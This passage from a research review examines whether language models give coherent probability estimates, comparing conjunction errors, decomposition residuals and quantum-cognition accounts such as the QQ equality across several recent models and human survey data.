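The same models did much worse on a test in which evidence accumulates in four steps and the probability should move steadily in one direction. In English, their estimates moved the wrong way in 28–33% of comparisons. *OptimismBench* suggests that the later stages of training correct errors on one-step rules more easily than errors in reasoning over several steps. Random variation may also explain some of the errors, since neighbouring steps could differ by only a few points.

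### The average gap in newer models

The Claude and Gemini models in that test all have successors. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested some of these successors on 20 new problems modelled on the Linda problem. One describes Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a field guide and lists every bird species he sees. The unlikely conjunct is that he drives a long-haul truck for a living, and the conjunction adds that he belongs to a birdwatching club.

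The models stated probabilities for each of the two conjuncts, their conjunction and their disjunction, either in four separate calls or together in one. Jhang then subtracted the probability of the unlikely conjunct from that of the conjunction. This gap is never positive in coherent answers. Averaging it over all 20 problems lets random variation cancel out, but counting the number of errors does not.

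| Model | Average gap, separate calls (points) | 95% interval | Average gap, one call (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −1.4 | −3.9 to 0.4 | −3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1.5 | −3.7 to 0.1 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | −1.1 | −2.1 to −0.2 | −4.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning effort | +0.1 | −1.0 to 1.5 | −3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +9.6 | 3.2 to 17.1 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.0 | 8.0 to 19.1 | −2.8 |

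The last two are open models, and both clearly overestimated conjunctions in separate calls. The commercial models showed no clear tendency to do so. Before collecting the main data, Jhang published a plan to test them for a positive gap. None of the tests found a statistically significant one, though the intervals are consistent with a small positive gap in three of the four cases.

A model can still make the error on some problems when its average gap has the right sign. When Jhang repeated some of the calls, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers typically had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If every problem had a gap of 1.4 points, the earlier formula would predict about a third of the pairs to be in the wrong order. This estimate is rough, because more than half of the repeated answers were identical and the gap varies between problems. But it shows why an error rate like the 18.8% that Jhang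 cites for GPT-5 is hard to interpret without knowing how much the answers vary.

Putting all the statements in one call lowered the gap for every model, by 2 to 3 points for the commercial ones and by 16 to 17 for the open ones. Kahneman and Tversky found a similar difference between people who judged both statements and people who judged only one. A model given both statements can apply the conjunction rule, which may hide a bias without removing it. Asking about each risk in a separate call removes this safeguard.

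Jhang also asked for five weighted estimates in a single answer, hoping their average would be less biased. The open models' average gaps in separate calls fell to 6.9 and 8.4 points, but with so few problems, these drops could be due to chance.

### Separating noise from incoherence

When gaps are averaged over problems, a model that overestimates some conjunctions and underestimates others can have an average gap of zero. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) avoids this by measuring incoherence on each question and asking some questions in several wordings. The test uses the law of total probability, from which the conjunction rule follows. The AI safety organisation LawZero plans to train a predictor whose probabilities stay consistent however a question is divided up, which prompted Potash to test how close ordinary models already come.

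In one question, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the prompt lists how each source's past reports turned out. It doesn't say whether one of them, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful, so the model has to infer this. The correct probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant has a probability of closing of 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is

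0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asks for each probability in a separate call, so that no answer can influence another. One call asks directly whether the plant will close. The others ask for the parts, which Potash combines as above into a second estimate, the decomposition. The difference between the two is the residual:

residual = log-odds of the direct answer − log-odds of the decomposition

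The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). A model that got every part right but gave 0.35 as its direct answer would have a residual of −0.62 − (−0.81), or about 0.2. A change from 1% to 2% is about as large on this scale as a change from 33% to 50%, which makes the scale suitable for rare risks. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts. Potash asked 60 of the questions in three wordings, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If a question's residuals in the three wordings were 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, they would average zero, so the model would be inconsistent across wordings but have no lasting incoherence. If they were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, they would average 0.4, and rewording the question would not remove that incoherence.

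An average of three answers still contains some noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, even a perfectly coherent model's averages will typically be 0.5 / √3 = 0.29 away from zero. Potash therefore subtracts the expected leftover:

persistent incoherence² = mean of (average residual)² − noise² / 3

Because each wording was a single call, the noise includes ordinary variation between calls as well as the effect of the wording.

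In the table, the lean is the average signed residual, which is positive if direct answers tend to be higher than decompositions. The last column gives the share of the variance due to persistent incoherence, which is the square of persistent incoherence divided by the sum of the squares of persistent incoherence and noise.

| Model | Mean size of residual | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence (95% interval) | Lean | Share that persists |
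|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | −0.01 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | +0.01 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | +0.08 | 44% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | +0.05 | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | −0.11 | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | −0.07 | 4% |
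| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | +0.14 | 23% |

The direct answer and the decomposition differed on average by less than 2 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and by about 6 points for Haiku. Noise was larger than persistent incoherence in every model, so averaging would remove much of the apparent incoherence in a single set of answers.

Repeating the questions would not remove all of the incoherence. The interval for persistent incoherence excludes zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, although the incoherence is small for GPT-6.1 Sol. GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual, but repeated questions would help much more with GLM because its residuals mostly scatter around zero. DeepSeek is almost exact on most questions and consistently wrong on a few. The intervals are wide because they rest on only 57 of the reworded questions (the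 other three tested a rule about causes), so the shares in the last column are rough.

The models' persistent incoherence survives rewording, but its direction varies from question to question. A consistent lean in one direction accounts for at most a sixth of the squared persistent incoherence in every model except GLM, which has little persistent incoherence to begin with. Subtracting a fixed amount from a model's answers would therefore correct very little. The direction of the lean also differs between models.

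The models did pass simpler checks. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive cases, such as a source being careful or careless, added up to within about 0.02 of 1 on a typical question. *OptimismBench* found totals much further from 1, but it tested older models on scenarios that gave them no records to work from.

### Questions about conjunctions

Potash's questions about conjunctions were among the hardest. Potash took them from HoVer, a collection of claims that each combine several facts, and replaced the real names so that models couldn't answer from memory. One claim says that a publisher has its headquarters in a certain building, that it publishes a certain author, and that the author's books cover certain subjects. Sources of varying reliability report on the parts, and the claim is true only if every part is true.

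When the prompt described the sources in words instead of numbers, the mean residual on these claims was 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini. On questions about which fault a machine had, also described in words, it was 0.11 for Haiku and 0.08 for Gemini, so vague wording alone can't explain the large residuals on the claims. GPT-6.1 Sol had the smallest residual on the claims, at 0.16.

Haiku and DeepSeek leaned upwards on conjunctions, meaning that they tended to rate the whole claim as more probable than their own estimates of the parts implied. Haiku's lean was +0.22 when the prompt gave all the numbers, and DeepSeek's was +0.19 when the prompt used words. Gemini leaned downwards by 0.32 when the prompt used words. If models had simply inherited the human error, all three should have leaned upwards.

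The upward leans show that some models overestimate conjunctions relative to their parts, but not how often they break the conjunction rule, because a model can overestimate a conjunction and still rate it below both conjuncts. In the publisher example, the correct probability is 0.487 that the company publishes the author and 0.458 that the whole claim is true, so a model that judged the parts correctly would need a residual of only about 0.12 to break the rule. If a conjunct had a probability of 0.6 and the conjunction 0.3, the model would need a residual of 1.25.

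### Incoherence as a warning sign

Potash's questions have correct answers, so accuracy can also be measured, and incoherent answers were less accurate. In every model, direct answers with larger residuals tended to have larger errors (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). Direct answers with a residual above 0.5 had two to five times the average error of those with a residual of at most 0.1.

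This is partly a matter of arithmetic, because if the direct answer and the decomposition are far apart, at least one of them must be far from the truth. The residual is therefore useful for forecasts, since a user can calculate it before anyone knows the outcome. A small residual is weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate, because both can be wrong in the same way. GPT-6.1 Sol's mean residual was 0.08, but its direct answers differed from the correct log-odds by 0.34 on average. Some of that error comes from prompts that expressed probabilities in words such as "usually", which have no exact numerical value.

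Longer reasoning didn't make models more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used about 400 and 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while Grok, GLM and Gemini used between 4,400 and 7,200 and were less coherent. These models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within each model. Answers to the wording that produced more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent.

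Breaking a question into parts didn't reliably improve the answers either. A model's decomposition was closer to the truth than its direct answer on only 39–49% of questions, depending on the model. When the two were far apart, the decomposition was better 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. A user can therefore treat a large residual as a sign of error, but would need to test that particular model on questions with known answers to decide which estimate to trust.

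## Do GPT-5's errors have the pattern the quantum account predicts?

Noise and quantum interference can both make the estimated probability of a conjunction higher than that of one of its conjuncts, so an error rate alone can't show what causes conjunction errors. But the two predict different patterns of errors. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, compared people's errors with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the same questions and concluded that GPT-5's errors fit the 2011 quantum model, which Pothos helped to develop.

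### The election task

Huang and colleagues wrote the questions to test their quantum sequential sampler, and put them to Americans just before the 2020 presidential election. Each person judged how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win three states, either Ohio, Missouri and Michigan or Georgia, Montana and Nevada. Huang and colleagues had picked these states after running pilot studies to find material likely to produce errors.

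Each person answered 78 questions. The first six were each about one candidate in one state. The other 72 each combined two states, with 24 conjunctions (such as "Biden wins Ohio and Trump wins Missouri"), 24 disjunctions and 24 conditional probabilities, and each pair of events appeared in both orders. No other candidate had a real chance, so "Trump wins Ohio" served as the negation of "Biden wins Ohio".

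In November 2025, Imannezhad and colleagues ran 553 sessions with GPT-5, one for each participant in two of Huang and colleagues' four groups. They began each session by telling GPT-5 that it was a person of the same age, gender, education and home state as the participant. The instructions were to give intuitive answers from 0 to 100 and to respond as if nobody knew yet who had won. With each new question, they sent GPT-5 these instructions and the seven most recent questions and answers. They chose seven to approximate human short-term memory.

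The score for a conjunction error is the amount by which the conjunction exceeds each conjunct, and the score for a double error is the amount by which it exceeds the higher one:

error = max(P(A and B) − P(A), 0) + max(P(A and B) − P(B), 0)

double error = max(P(A and B) − max(P(A), P(B)), 0)

If A has a probability of 0.70, B has 0.32 and the conjunction has 0.35, the error is 0.03 and the double error is 0. The scores for disjunctions instead measure how far "A or B" falls below A, below B and below the lower of the two.

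| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions with an error | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Double errors, as a share of conjunction errors | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Disjunctions with an error | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Double errors, as a share of disjunction errors | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| Average distance of P(A) + P(not A) from 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average distance of the four conjunctions' total from 1 | 1.250 | 0.00108 |
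| Correlation between conjunction and disjunction errors | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The "four conjunctions" are the four possible results in a pair of states, so their probabilities should add up to 1. GPT-5's almost always did, while people's totals were off by more than 1 on average. GPT-5 made roughly 2,500 conjunction errors, but only about a dozen were double errors.

The figure of 37% for people is doubtful. Huang and colleagues reported that 62% of conjunction errors in their full sample of 1,162 people were double errors. If both figures were right, double errors would make up about 85% of conjunction errors in the half of the sample that Imannezhad and colleagues left out, yet Huang and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between the groups. One of the papers may have swapped the labels. Whichever figure is right, people made far more double errors than GPT-5.

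GPT-5's training data included the 2020 result, which might have made its answers more coherent. Imannezhad and colleagues therefore repeated the task with 100 of the personas and the 2028 election, asking about "the Democratic candidate" and "the Republican candidate". Errors fell to 12.9% of conjunctions and 14.7% of disjunctions, so hindsight doesn't explain the low rates. GPT-5 also seems to have largely followed the instruction to ignore the 2020 result, since on average its estimates gave Trump a better chance than Biden of winning Georgia, which Biden won.

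The personas' age, gender and education had no clear effect on GPT-5's error rates, but the set of states had a strong effect.

### The case for the quantum model

Imannezhad and colleagues point to three similarities between GPT-5 and the 2011 model: single errors without double ones, near-perfect complementarity, and a link between conjunction and disjunction errors. Explaining GPT-5's answers doesn't require the noise that the quantum sequential sampler adds. The researchers therefore argue that GPT-5's reasoning resembles "a noise-free quantum model", and that GPT-5 is not just a more accurate version of a person.

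They also point out that their main evidence, the correlation of 0.97, may be a floor effect, because GPT-5 made so few errors of either kind. When most sessions contain hardly any errors, a few sessions with many errors of both kinds can produce a high correlation. To rule this out, they would need a task on which GPT-5 makes many errors, and they haven't found one.

### Arithmetic can produce the correlation

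Even with plenty of errors, the correlation might not point to a quantum model. The published figures suggest a simpler explanation, though Imannezhad and colleagues did not test it. In ordinary probability theory,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

This is the inclusion–exclusion rule. It subtracts the conjunction because adding P(A) and P(B) counts the overlap twice. Suppose a judge uses this rule to work out disjunctions but rates a conjunction too high by mistake, so that P(A and B) = P(B) + e. Then

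P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(B) − e = P(A) − e

The disjunction is then too low by the same amount as the conjunction is too high. If Biden has a 70% chance in Michigan and 32% in Ohio, and the judge gives him 34% to win both, the rule gives 70 + 32 − 34 = 68% for winning at least one. The conjunction is 2 points above Ohio, and the disjunction is 2 points below Michigan. A double conjunction error also produces a double disjunction error of the same size. Under this rule, every session would have equal scores for the two kinds of error, and the correlation between them would be 1, whatever caused the conjunction errors.

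GPT-5 could have reached the same result more simply, by subtracting one of its earlier answers from 100%. "Trump wins Ohio or Missouri" is true unless Biden wins both. Suppose GPT-5 gives Biden a 9% chance and Trump a 91% chance of winning Missouri, then gives Biden a 10% chance of winning both Missouri and Ohio, a conjunction error of 1 point. Subtracting that 10% from 100% would give 90% for "Trump wins Ohio or Missouri", 1 point below the 91% it gave Trump in Missouri.

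The prompts may have made this especially easy. In the human experiment, participants judged the four conjunctions for a pair of states just before the four disjunctions. If GPT-5's sessions kept this order, then whenever it judged a disjunction, its seven most recent answers included all four conjunctions for the same pair.

The 2011 model also calculates the probability of "A or B" by subtracting the probability of "neither" from 1. This step links the two kinds of error in the quantum model, but it is ordinary logic. Any judge who uses it will show the link, with or without interference.

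The difference between the two sets of states may have raised the correlation further. Suppose the two groups of sessions are equal in size and their average scores differ by k standard deviations on both kinds of error. If the correlation within each group is r, the correlation in the combined data is

(r + k²/4) / (1 + k²/4)

With k = 3, a correlation of 0.90 within each group becomes 0.97 overall. But with no correlation within the groups, k would have to be more than 11 to produce 0.97, so the states are unlikely to explain the whole correlation. Reporting the correlation separately for each group would settle this, but Imannezhad and colleagues give only the combined figure.

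The correlation of 0.03 in people is hard for several theories to explain. The noise-free quantum model predicts a strong link between the two kinds of error, and arithmetic would also produce one. Differences in noise between people should create a positive correlation too, because noisier people would make more errors of both kinds. One possible explanation is the overestimation that Huang and colleagues found. Someone who rates all combinations too high will make more conjunction errors but fewer disjunction errors, which could cancel the effect of noise.

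### Why double errors were rare

Imannezhad and colleagues report the differences between the candidates' probabilities. GPT-5's two probabilities for each state added up to almost exactly 100%, so its average estimates can be calculated from those differences.

| State | Trump wins | Biden wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 68% | 32% |
| Missouri | 91% | 9% |
| Michigan | 30% | 70% |
| Georgia | 55% | 45% |
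| Montana | 92% | 8% |
| Nevada | 34% | 66% |

If Biden wins Missouri, he will almost certainly win Michigan too. The probability that he wins both is therefore only slightly below the 9% for Missouri alone, and an error of a point or two is enough to put the conjunction above 9%. For a double error, GPT-5 would have to put the conjunction above 70%, the probability for Michigan.

This fits the noise model of Costello and colleagues, which predicts the most errors when a conjunction is nearly as probable as its less likely conjunct. In half of the task's conjunctions, the same candidate wins both states, and the two states are always at least 21 points apart. If all of GPT-5's errors fell on these conjunctions, the error rate there would be about 38%. Small random variation could produce that rate with almost no double errors. People made many double errors on the same states, so their errors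 must often have been much larger.

Noise produces more double errors when the conjuncts have similar probabilities. Suppose two states nearly always vote the same way, and a language model's estimates average 50% and 49% for the single states and 47% for the conjunction. If each estimate varies independently with a standard deviation of 3 points, about 14% of the conjunction estimates will exceed both single-state estimates, and these double errors will make up a third of all errors. The election task had few such conjunctions, so the absence of double errors is only weak evidence for an account that rules them out.

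### What the totals show

GPT-5's near-perfect complementarity is also weak evidence for the quantum model, because its answers were most coherent where it could see its earlier ones. The six questions about single states came first, so when GPT-5 judged Trump's chances in Ohio after Biden's, its answer for Biden was still in the prompt and it could simply subtract that from 100%. By the eighth question about two states, all six single-state answers had dropped out of the prompt, so GPT-5 judged most conjunctions without seeing them.

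Imannezhad and colleagues expected memory length to have only a minor effect, but they did not vary it. Jhang's experiment suggests it could matter, since all six models moved closer to the conjunction rule when they judged the statements in one call instead of four. People also judged the single states one after another and still missed by 25 points on average, so asking related questions close together doesn't prevent errors in everyone. But people have to remember their previous answers, which a language model can reread exactly.

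The totals for the four conjunctions are a bigger problem for the quantum explanation. Huang and colleagues note that the four quantum probabilities must add up to 1 if a person always considers the two events in the same order. But in the 2011 model, people consider the more likely event first, so the order changes from one conjunction to the next.

In the earlier Linda example, "not a bank teller" is the most likely of the four single statements, with a probability of 0.970. Both conjunctions that contain it start from it, so their probabilities add up to 0.970. The two that contain "bank teller" start from the question about feminism and have probabilities of 0.221 and 0.088. The probabilities of all four conjunctions add up to 1.279.

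More generally, if B is less likely than A, not A and not B, the four conjunctions add up to

P(A then B) + P(not A then B) + P(not B)

If P(A then B) exceeds P(B) by e, the total is at least 1 + e. In a version with one axis for each answer, the total has the same minimum for an error of size e on any of the four conjunctions.

GPT-5's totals don't show this excess. It answered in whole numbers, so any total that differed from 100 was off by at least 1 point. The average difference was 0.108 points, so at most 10.8% of the totals differed from 100. But 18.8% of the conjunctions contained an error, so at least 18.8% of the sets did too, even if all four conjunctions were wrong in every set that had an error. At least 8% of the sets therefore contained an error and still added up to exactly 100.

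Rounding might hide an excess when the error is only 1 point. GPT-5 may also have chosen its last answer in each set to make the total 100%, but then that adjustment, not a quantum model, would explain the totals. A quantum model could also produce totals of exactly 100% if GPT-5 always considered the same state first. But then a conjunction's probability could exceed only that of the state considered second, and the study doesn't report whether the conjunctions followed that pattern.

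### An experiment that could separate the explanations

In the table, "random noise" means that each answer varies independently. "Noise with arithmetic" means that GPT-5's answers for the conjunctions vary, but it calculates other answers from earlier ones.

| Measure | 2011 quantum model | Random noise | Noise with arithmetic | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double errors | None | Frequent only if the conjuncts are close | Frequent only if the conjuncts are close | Almost none, with conjuncts mostly far apart |
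| P(A) + P(not A) | Exactly 1 | Varies | Exactly 1 if the earlier answer is visible | Almost exactly 1 |
| Total of the four conjunctions | Above 1 if the least likely event's conjunction has an error | Varies | Exactly 1 if the earlier answers are visible | Almost exactly 1 |
| Conjunction and disjunction errors | Equal in total size | Loosely linked | Equal in total size | Correlation of 0.97 |
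| Effect of averaging many answers | Errors remain | Most errors disappear | Most errors disappear | Not tested |
| Effect of hiding earlier answers | None | None | Link between the errors weakens | Not tested |

The clearest test would ask every question in a separate call with no earlier answers, repeat each one about 50 times and average the results. It would include some pairs of states with very different probabilities, like Missouri and Michigan, and others that are almost equally likely and tend to vote together. If noise causes the errors, single answers about the similar states should include many double errors, and nearly all the errors should disappear from the averages. If the quantum model is right, the similar states should produce almost no errors, while errors for the dissimilar states should remain in the averages and push the four conjunctions' total above 1.

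The same experiment could use P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), a sum from Costello and Watts in which the noise cancels. The sum should average about zero if the errors come from noise, with or without arithmetic, but generally not if the quantum model is right. In the Linda example, the sum is −0.066.

If errors remain after averaging, researchers could ask GPT-5 the two separate questions in one conversation, in each order, and see whether its answers change. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues showed that a quantum model of this kind can produce conjunction errors only if question order also affects the answers. Swapping the two halves of a conjunction wouldn't test for this effect, because word order makes no difference in the 2011 model. Huang and colleagues found almost no difference in people's answers when they swapped the halves.

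The quantum account's law of reciprocity can be tested on answers GPT-5 has already given. The law requires "Biden wins Michigan, given that he wins Missouri" to be as probable as "Biden wins Missouri, given that he wins Michigan". Anyone who follows American politics would put the first near 100% and the second much lower. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, people's answers supported this equality for only 6 of 24 pairs. GPT-5 answered the same conditional questions, but Imannezhad and colleagues don't report whether its answers satisfy the equality. A violation would rule out only the single-axis version of the quantum model.

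### Claims of interference in other models

According to its abstract, the 2026 preprint *Emergent Non-Classical Probabilistic Structure in Large Language Models Under Contextual Modulations* tested several language models on order effects, conjunction errors, belief revision, base rates and ambiguous questions. All the models broke the law of total probability, and their answers depended on the order of the questions. The abstract describes these departures from classical probability as structured interference, with a phase and an upper limit, and adds that this doesn't mean neural networks use quantum physics. It doesn't name the models or give any figures, so it doesn't show how large the effects were.

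In quantum models, the phase is an angle θ that determines the size and sign of the interference. If p₁ and p₂ are the contributions of the two cases that the law of total probability would add, the direct probability is

P(X) = p₁ + p₂ + 2√(p₁p₂) cos θ

Because cos θ lies between −1 and 1, the interference can't exceed 2√(p₁p₂) in either direction. In the Linda example, p₁ is 0.221 and p₂ is 0.088, so some phase θ fits any direct probability from 0.030 to 0.587. Because this range is so wide, finding a phase that fits the answers is a weak test. A better test would be to estimate the phase from some questions and use it to predict the answers to others.

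The abstract also reports that no single ordinary probability model could produce all the answers. That is true of any answers that break the law of total probability, even if random variation is the cause. The abstract describes the departures as not random but doesn't mention a comparison with a noise model.

Interference that isn't noise could still have a classical explanation. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) points out that classical models can produce interference and conjunction errors if answering one question changes the state that produces the next answer. Suppose 3% of people say "yes" when asked directly whether Linda is a bank teller. If they are asked first whether she is a feminist, 88% say "yes", and thinking about feminists then leads a quarter of those people to say "yes" to "bank teller" as well. So 22% say "yes" to both, compared with the 3% who say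 "yes" to "bank teller" when asked directly. The first question changed people's minds, and ordinary probabilities can describe that change.

Some current models depart only slightly from the law of total probability. In Potash's tests, the median gap between a direct answer and the sum over cases was 0.3 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.5. On synthetic questions that stated every number, the average gap was at most 0.055 log-odds in all seven models, or little more than 1 percentage point near 50%. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash tend to err in opposite directions on conjunctions. A quantum model could fit both by using different phases, but it would explain the difference only if it predicted those phases in advance.

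## What limits the transfer of a model of human judgement to a text predictor

The quantum account describes someone whose state of mind changes each time they answer a question. To apply it to a language model, a researcher has to say what in the model corresponds to the state of mind and how answering changes it.

### Where a belief state could be

A language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same during use, but the text it receives changes. In a conversation, the model receives the whole transcript before each answer. If it has answered "yes" to "Is Linda a feminist?", that "yes" is part of its input when it answers a later question about bank tellers. The transcript can therefore represent the belief state, and adding an answer to it can represent the change that answering causes. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*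 (Kang, 2026) uses this correspondence to test a language model for order effects.

Jhang found that two open models, on average, rated conjunctions too high only in separate calls. Separate calls share no transcript, so an earlier answer can't have caused these errors. The quantum account could still apply if the model considered feminism and then bank tellers within the call about the conjunction. A model that reasons in writing might do this, and a researcher could look for the two steps in what it writes.

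A model that answers at once would have to take both steps in its activations, the lists of numbers it computes while reading a prompt. These lists are vectors, like the arrow in the quantum model, but a standard language model computes probabilities differently. It gives each possible token a score, raises *e* to the power of that score, and divides by the total for all tokens, whereas the quantum model squares the length of a projection. The language model's earlier computations might still imitate a projection, but researchers would have to find evidence of this in the activations.

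### Coherent text and incoherent numbers

A language model's distribution over texts obeys ordinary probability theory exactly. As the two sentences about Linda showed, the model never gives a text a higher probability than the text's own beginning. The law of total probability also holds, because the probability of a beginning equals the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that continue it.

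None of this constrains the numbers the model writes. Suppose it answers "2%" with probability 0.9 when asked for the probability of a flood, and "3%" with probability 0.9 when asked for the probability of an earthquake and a flood. Each 0.9 is conditional on a different prompt, and no rule of probability connects them. The two percentages break the conjunction rule only when read as claims about the world. A model that perfectly predicted the answers of Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters would have to reproduce their incoherent estimates.

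The same is true of the token probabilities of "yes" and "no". Here are four invented ones:

| Text so far | Probability that "yes" comes next |
|---|---|
| Flood question | 0.10 |
| Earthquake question | 0.20 |
| Earthquake question, "yes", flood question | 0.60 |
| Earthquake question, "no", flood question | 0.10 |

The model outputs "yes" to both questions with probability 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, which is more than the 0.10 for the flood question alone. After the earthquake question, the total probability of "yes" to the flood question is 0.12 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.20. In the quantum account, this is a conjunction error with an interference term of −0.10. But all four numbers are ordinary conditional probabilities. They would conflict only if the model received the same text when the flood question was asked alone as when it followed another question.

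*Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* proves a general version of this. Any set of answers to sequences of questions has a classical model in which answering changes the state, as long as later questions don't affect earlier answers. In the proof, each state is a list of the questions and answers so far. This is artificial for a person, since nobody thinks that a mind is a list of its previous answers, but it comes close to literally describing a language model in a conversation. Interference in a language model's answers therefore can't show that ordinary probability theory fails to describe them.

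### The QQ equality

A better test would be a pattern that the quantum model requires and most classical models don't produce. The QQ ("quantum question") equality is the best candidate. In a September 1997 poll, Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half heard the question about Clinton first, and half heard the one about Gore first.

| | "Yes" when asked first | "Yes" when asked second |
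|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

The order clearly mattered, since the gap between the two men shrank from 18 points to 3. But the share of people who said "yes" about one man and "no" about the other hardly changed. It was 0.221 in one order and 0.225 in the other. In symbols, the QQ equality is q = 0, where

q = P(answers differ, A first) − P(answers differ, B first)

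In the two-dimensional model of Linda, the chance that the two answers differ depends only on the angle between the axes, and it is 0.75 whichever question comes first. With more dimensions, the chance can also depend on the belief state, but it is still the same in both orders. This prediction of equality has no adjustable parameters, so it could easily have failed. Kang reports that it holds closely in 72 human data sets, most of them from national surveys.

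There are exceptions. The answers in one of Boyer-Kassem and colleagues' tasks broke the equality, and *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory* (Fuyama, Khrennikov and Ozawa, 2025) cites data that also break it, on how readers perceive literature.

Kang also proves that a simple classical habit satisfies the equality. Suppose people answer the first question according to their own opinion. On the second question they repeat their first answer with probability r, and otherwise answer as if nobody had asked them anything before. If u and v are the chances of "yes" to A and B when each comes first, the chance that the two answers differ is

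(1 − r) × [u(1 − v) + (1 − u)v]

Swapping u and v leaves this expression unchanged, so q is zero for any r. With the poll's first-position figures (u = 0.50 and v = 0.68) and r = 0.55, the answers differ 22.5% of the time. The predicted second-position figures are 60% for Clinton and 58% for Gore, close to the actual 57% and 60%.

Repetition doesn't explain the surveys in general, however. If it did, order effects should be larger when the two first-position percentages are further apart, but Kang notes that the researchers who assembled the 72 data sets found a correlation of only 0.04.

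*Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* describes a different classical model that fits the Clinton and Gore poll to within 0.75%. In this model, everyone has an opinion of both men, and answering about one can change their opinion of the other. Some people keep their other opinion, some change it to match their first answer, and some change it to the opposite. People who keep their opinions give two different answers only if those opinions differed to begin with, people who match never do, and people who take the opposite always do. None of this depends on the order of the questions, so the equality holds. The close fit isn't impressive in itself, because the model has 11 adjustable proportions and the poll provides only six independent ones.

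But this classical model can combine order effects with consistent answers to a repeated question, and Fuyama and colleagues point out that the projection model can't. If someone answers about Clinton, then Gore, then Clinton again, one would expect the same answer about Clinton both times. Under the projection model of the Linda example, however, someone who says "yes" to "feminist" and then answers the bank teller question would say "yes" to "feminist" again only 62.5% of the time. A language model can reread its first answer in the transcript, so it would probably repeat it. Researchers could easily test this, and a language model that showed order effects but always repeated its answers would rule out projection.

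### Contextuality after direct influence

Physicists call a system contextual when no single assignment of values can account for its results in every context. In human judgement, an answer usually changes with its context simply because the context influenced it. *Contextuality-by-Default*, a theory developed by Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Janne Kujala, separates contextuality from this direct influence. *Probabilistic Contextuality in EPR/Bohm-type Systems with Signaling Allowed* (2014) defines contextuality as what remains after allowing for direct influences, and finds such influences in almost all psychological experiments.

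The Clinton and Gore poll shows how the allowance works. Imagine that every respondent had answered in both orders. To account for the percentages, at least 7% must have changed their answer about Clinton and at least 8% their answer about Gore. If no more people changed than necessary, at most 15% could have switched between giving matching answers and giving different ones. The share of people with differing answers could therefore have changed by up to 15 points without any contextuality, and it changed by 0.4 points. In general, Kang shows that two yes-or-no questions are contextual only if

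|q| > |change in "yes" to A| + |change in "yes" to B|

So answers that satisfy the QQ equality exactly are never contextual by this definition. Advocates regard the equality as the best sign of quantum judgement, but it rules out the kind of context-dependence that would be hardest to explain classically.

Other experiments may have found such context-dependence in people. *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful* (2017) reports contextuality in human choices on top of direct influences. However, *Contextuality in Human Decision Making in the Presence of Direct Influences* (2019) objects that the theory measures direct influence only by its average. Suppose that half of people say "yes" to whichever question comes first. When Clinton comes first, everyone gives the same answer about Gore, and when Gore comes first, everyone gives the opposite answer about Clinton. The share of "yes" answers to each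 question is 50% in both orders, so the measured influence is zero, but the share of people whose two answers differ goes from 0 to 100%. The formula would give the strongest possible contextuality, although each second answer was simply a response to the first.

### Kang's test of a language model

Kang tested the QQ equality and contextuality on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, using 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from old surveys. Three used a survey question with different names, such as Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, in case the model had memorised the original. Five were new, such as whether to interview a job applicant with a gap in employment and whether to interview another who had changed jobs five times in six years.

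Kang recorded the model's token probabilities for both answers to the first question, then added each answer to the transcript in turn and recorded the probabilities for the second question. Kang multiplied the probabilities of the first and second answers to get the probability of each pair of answers. Kang then repeated the process with the questions in reverse order. For the 13 question pairs based on surveys, the model had to answer "A" or "B", and Kang ran each pair twice, swapping which letter stood for which answer.

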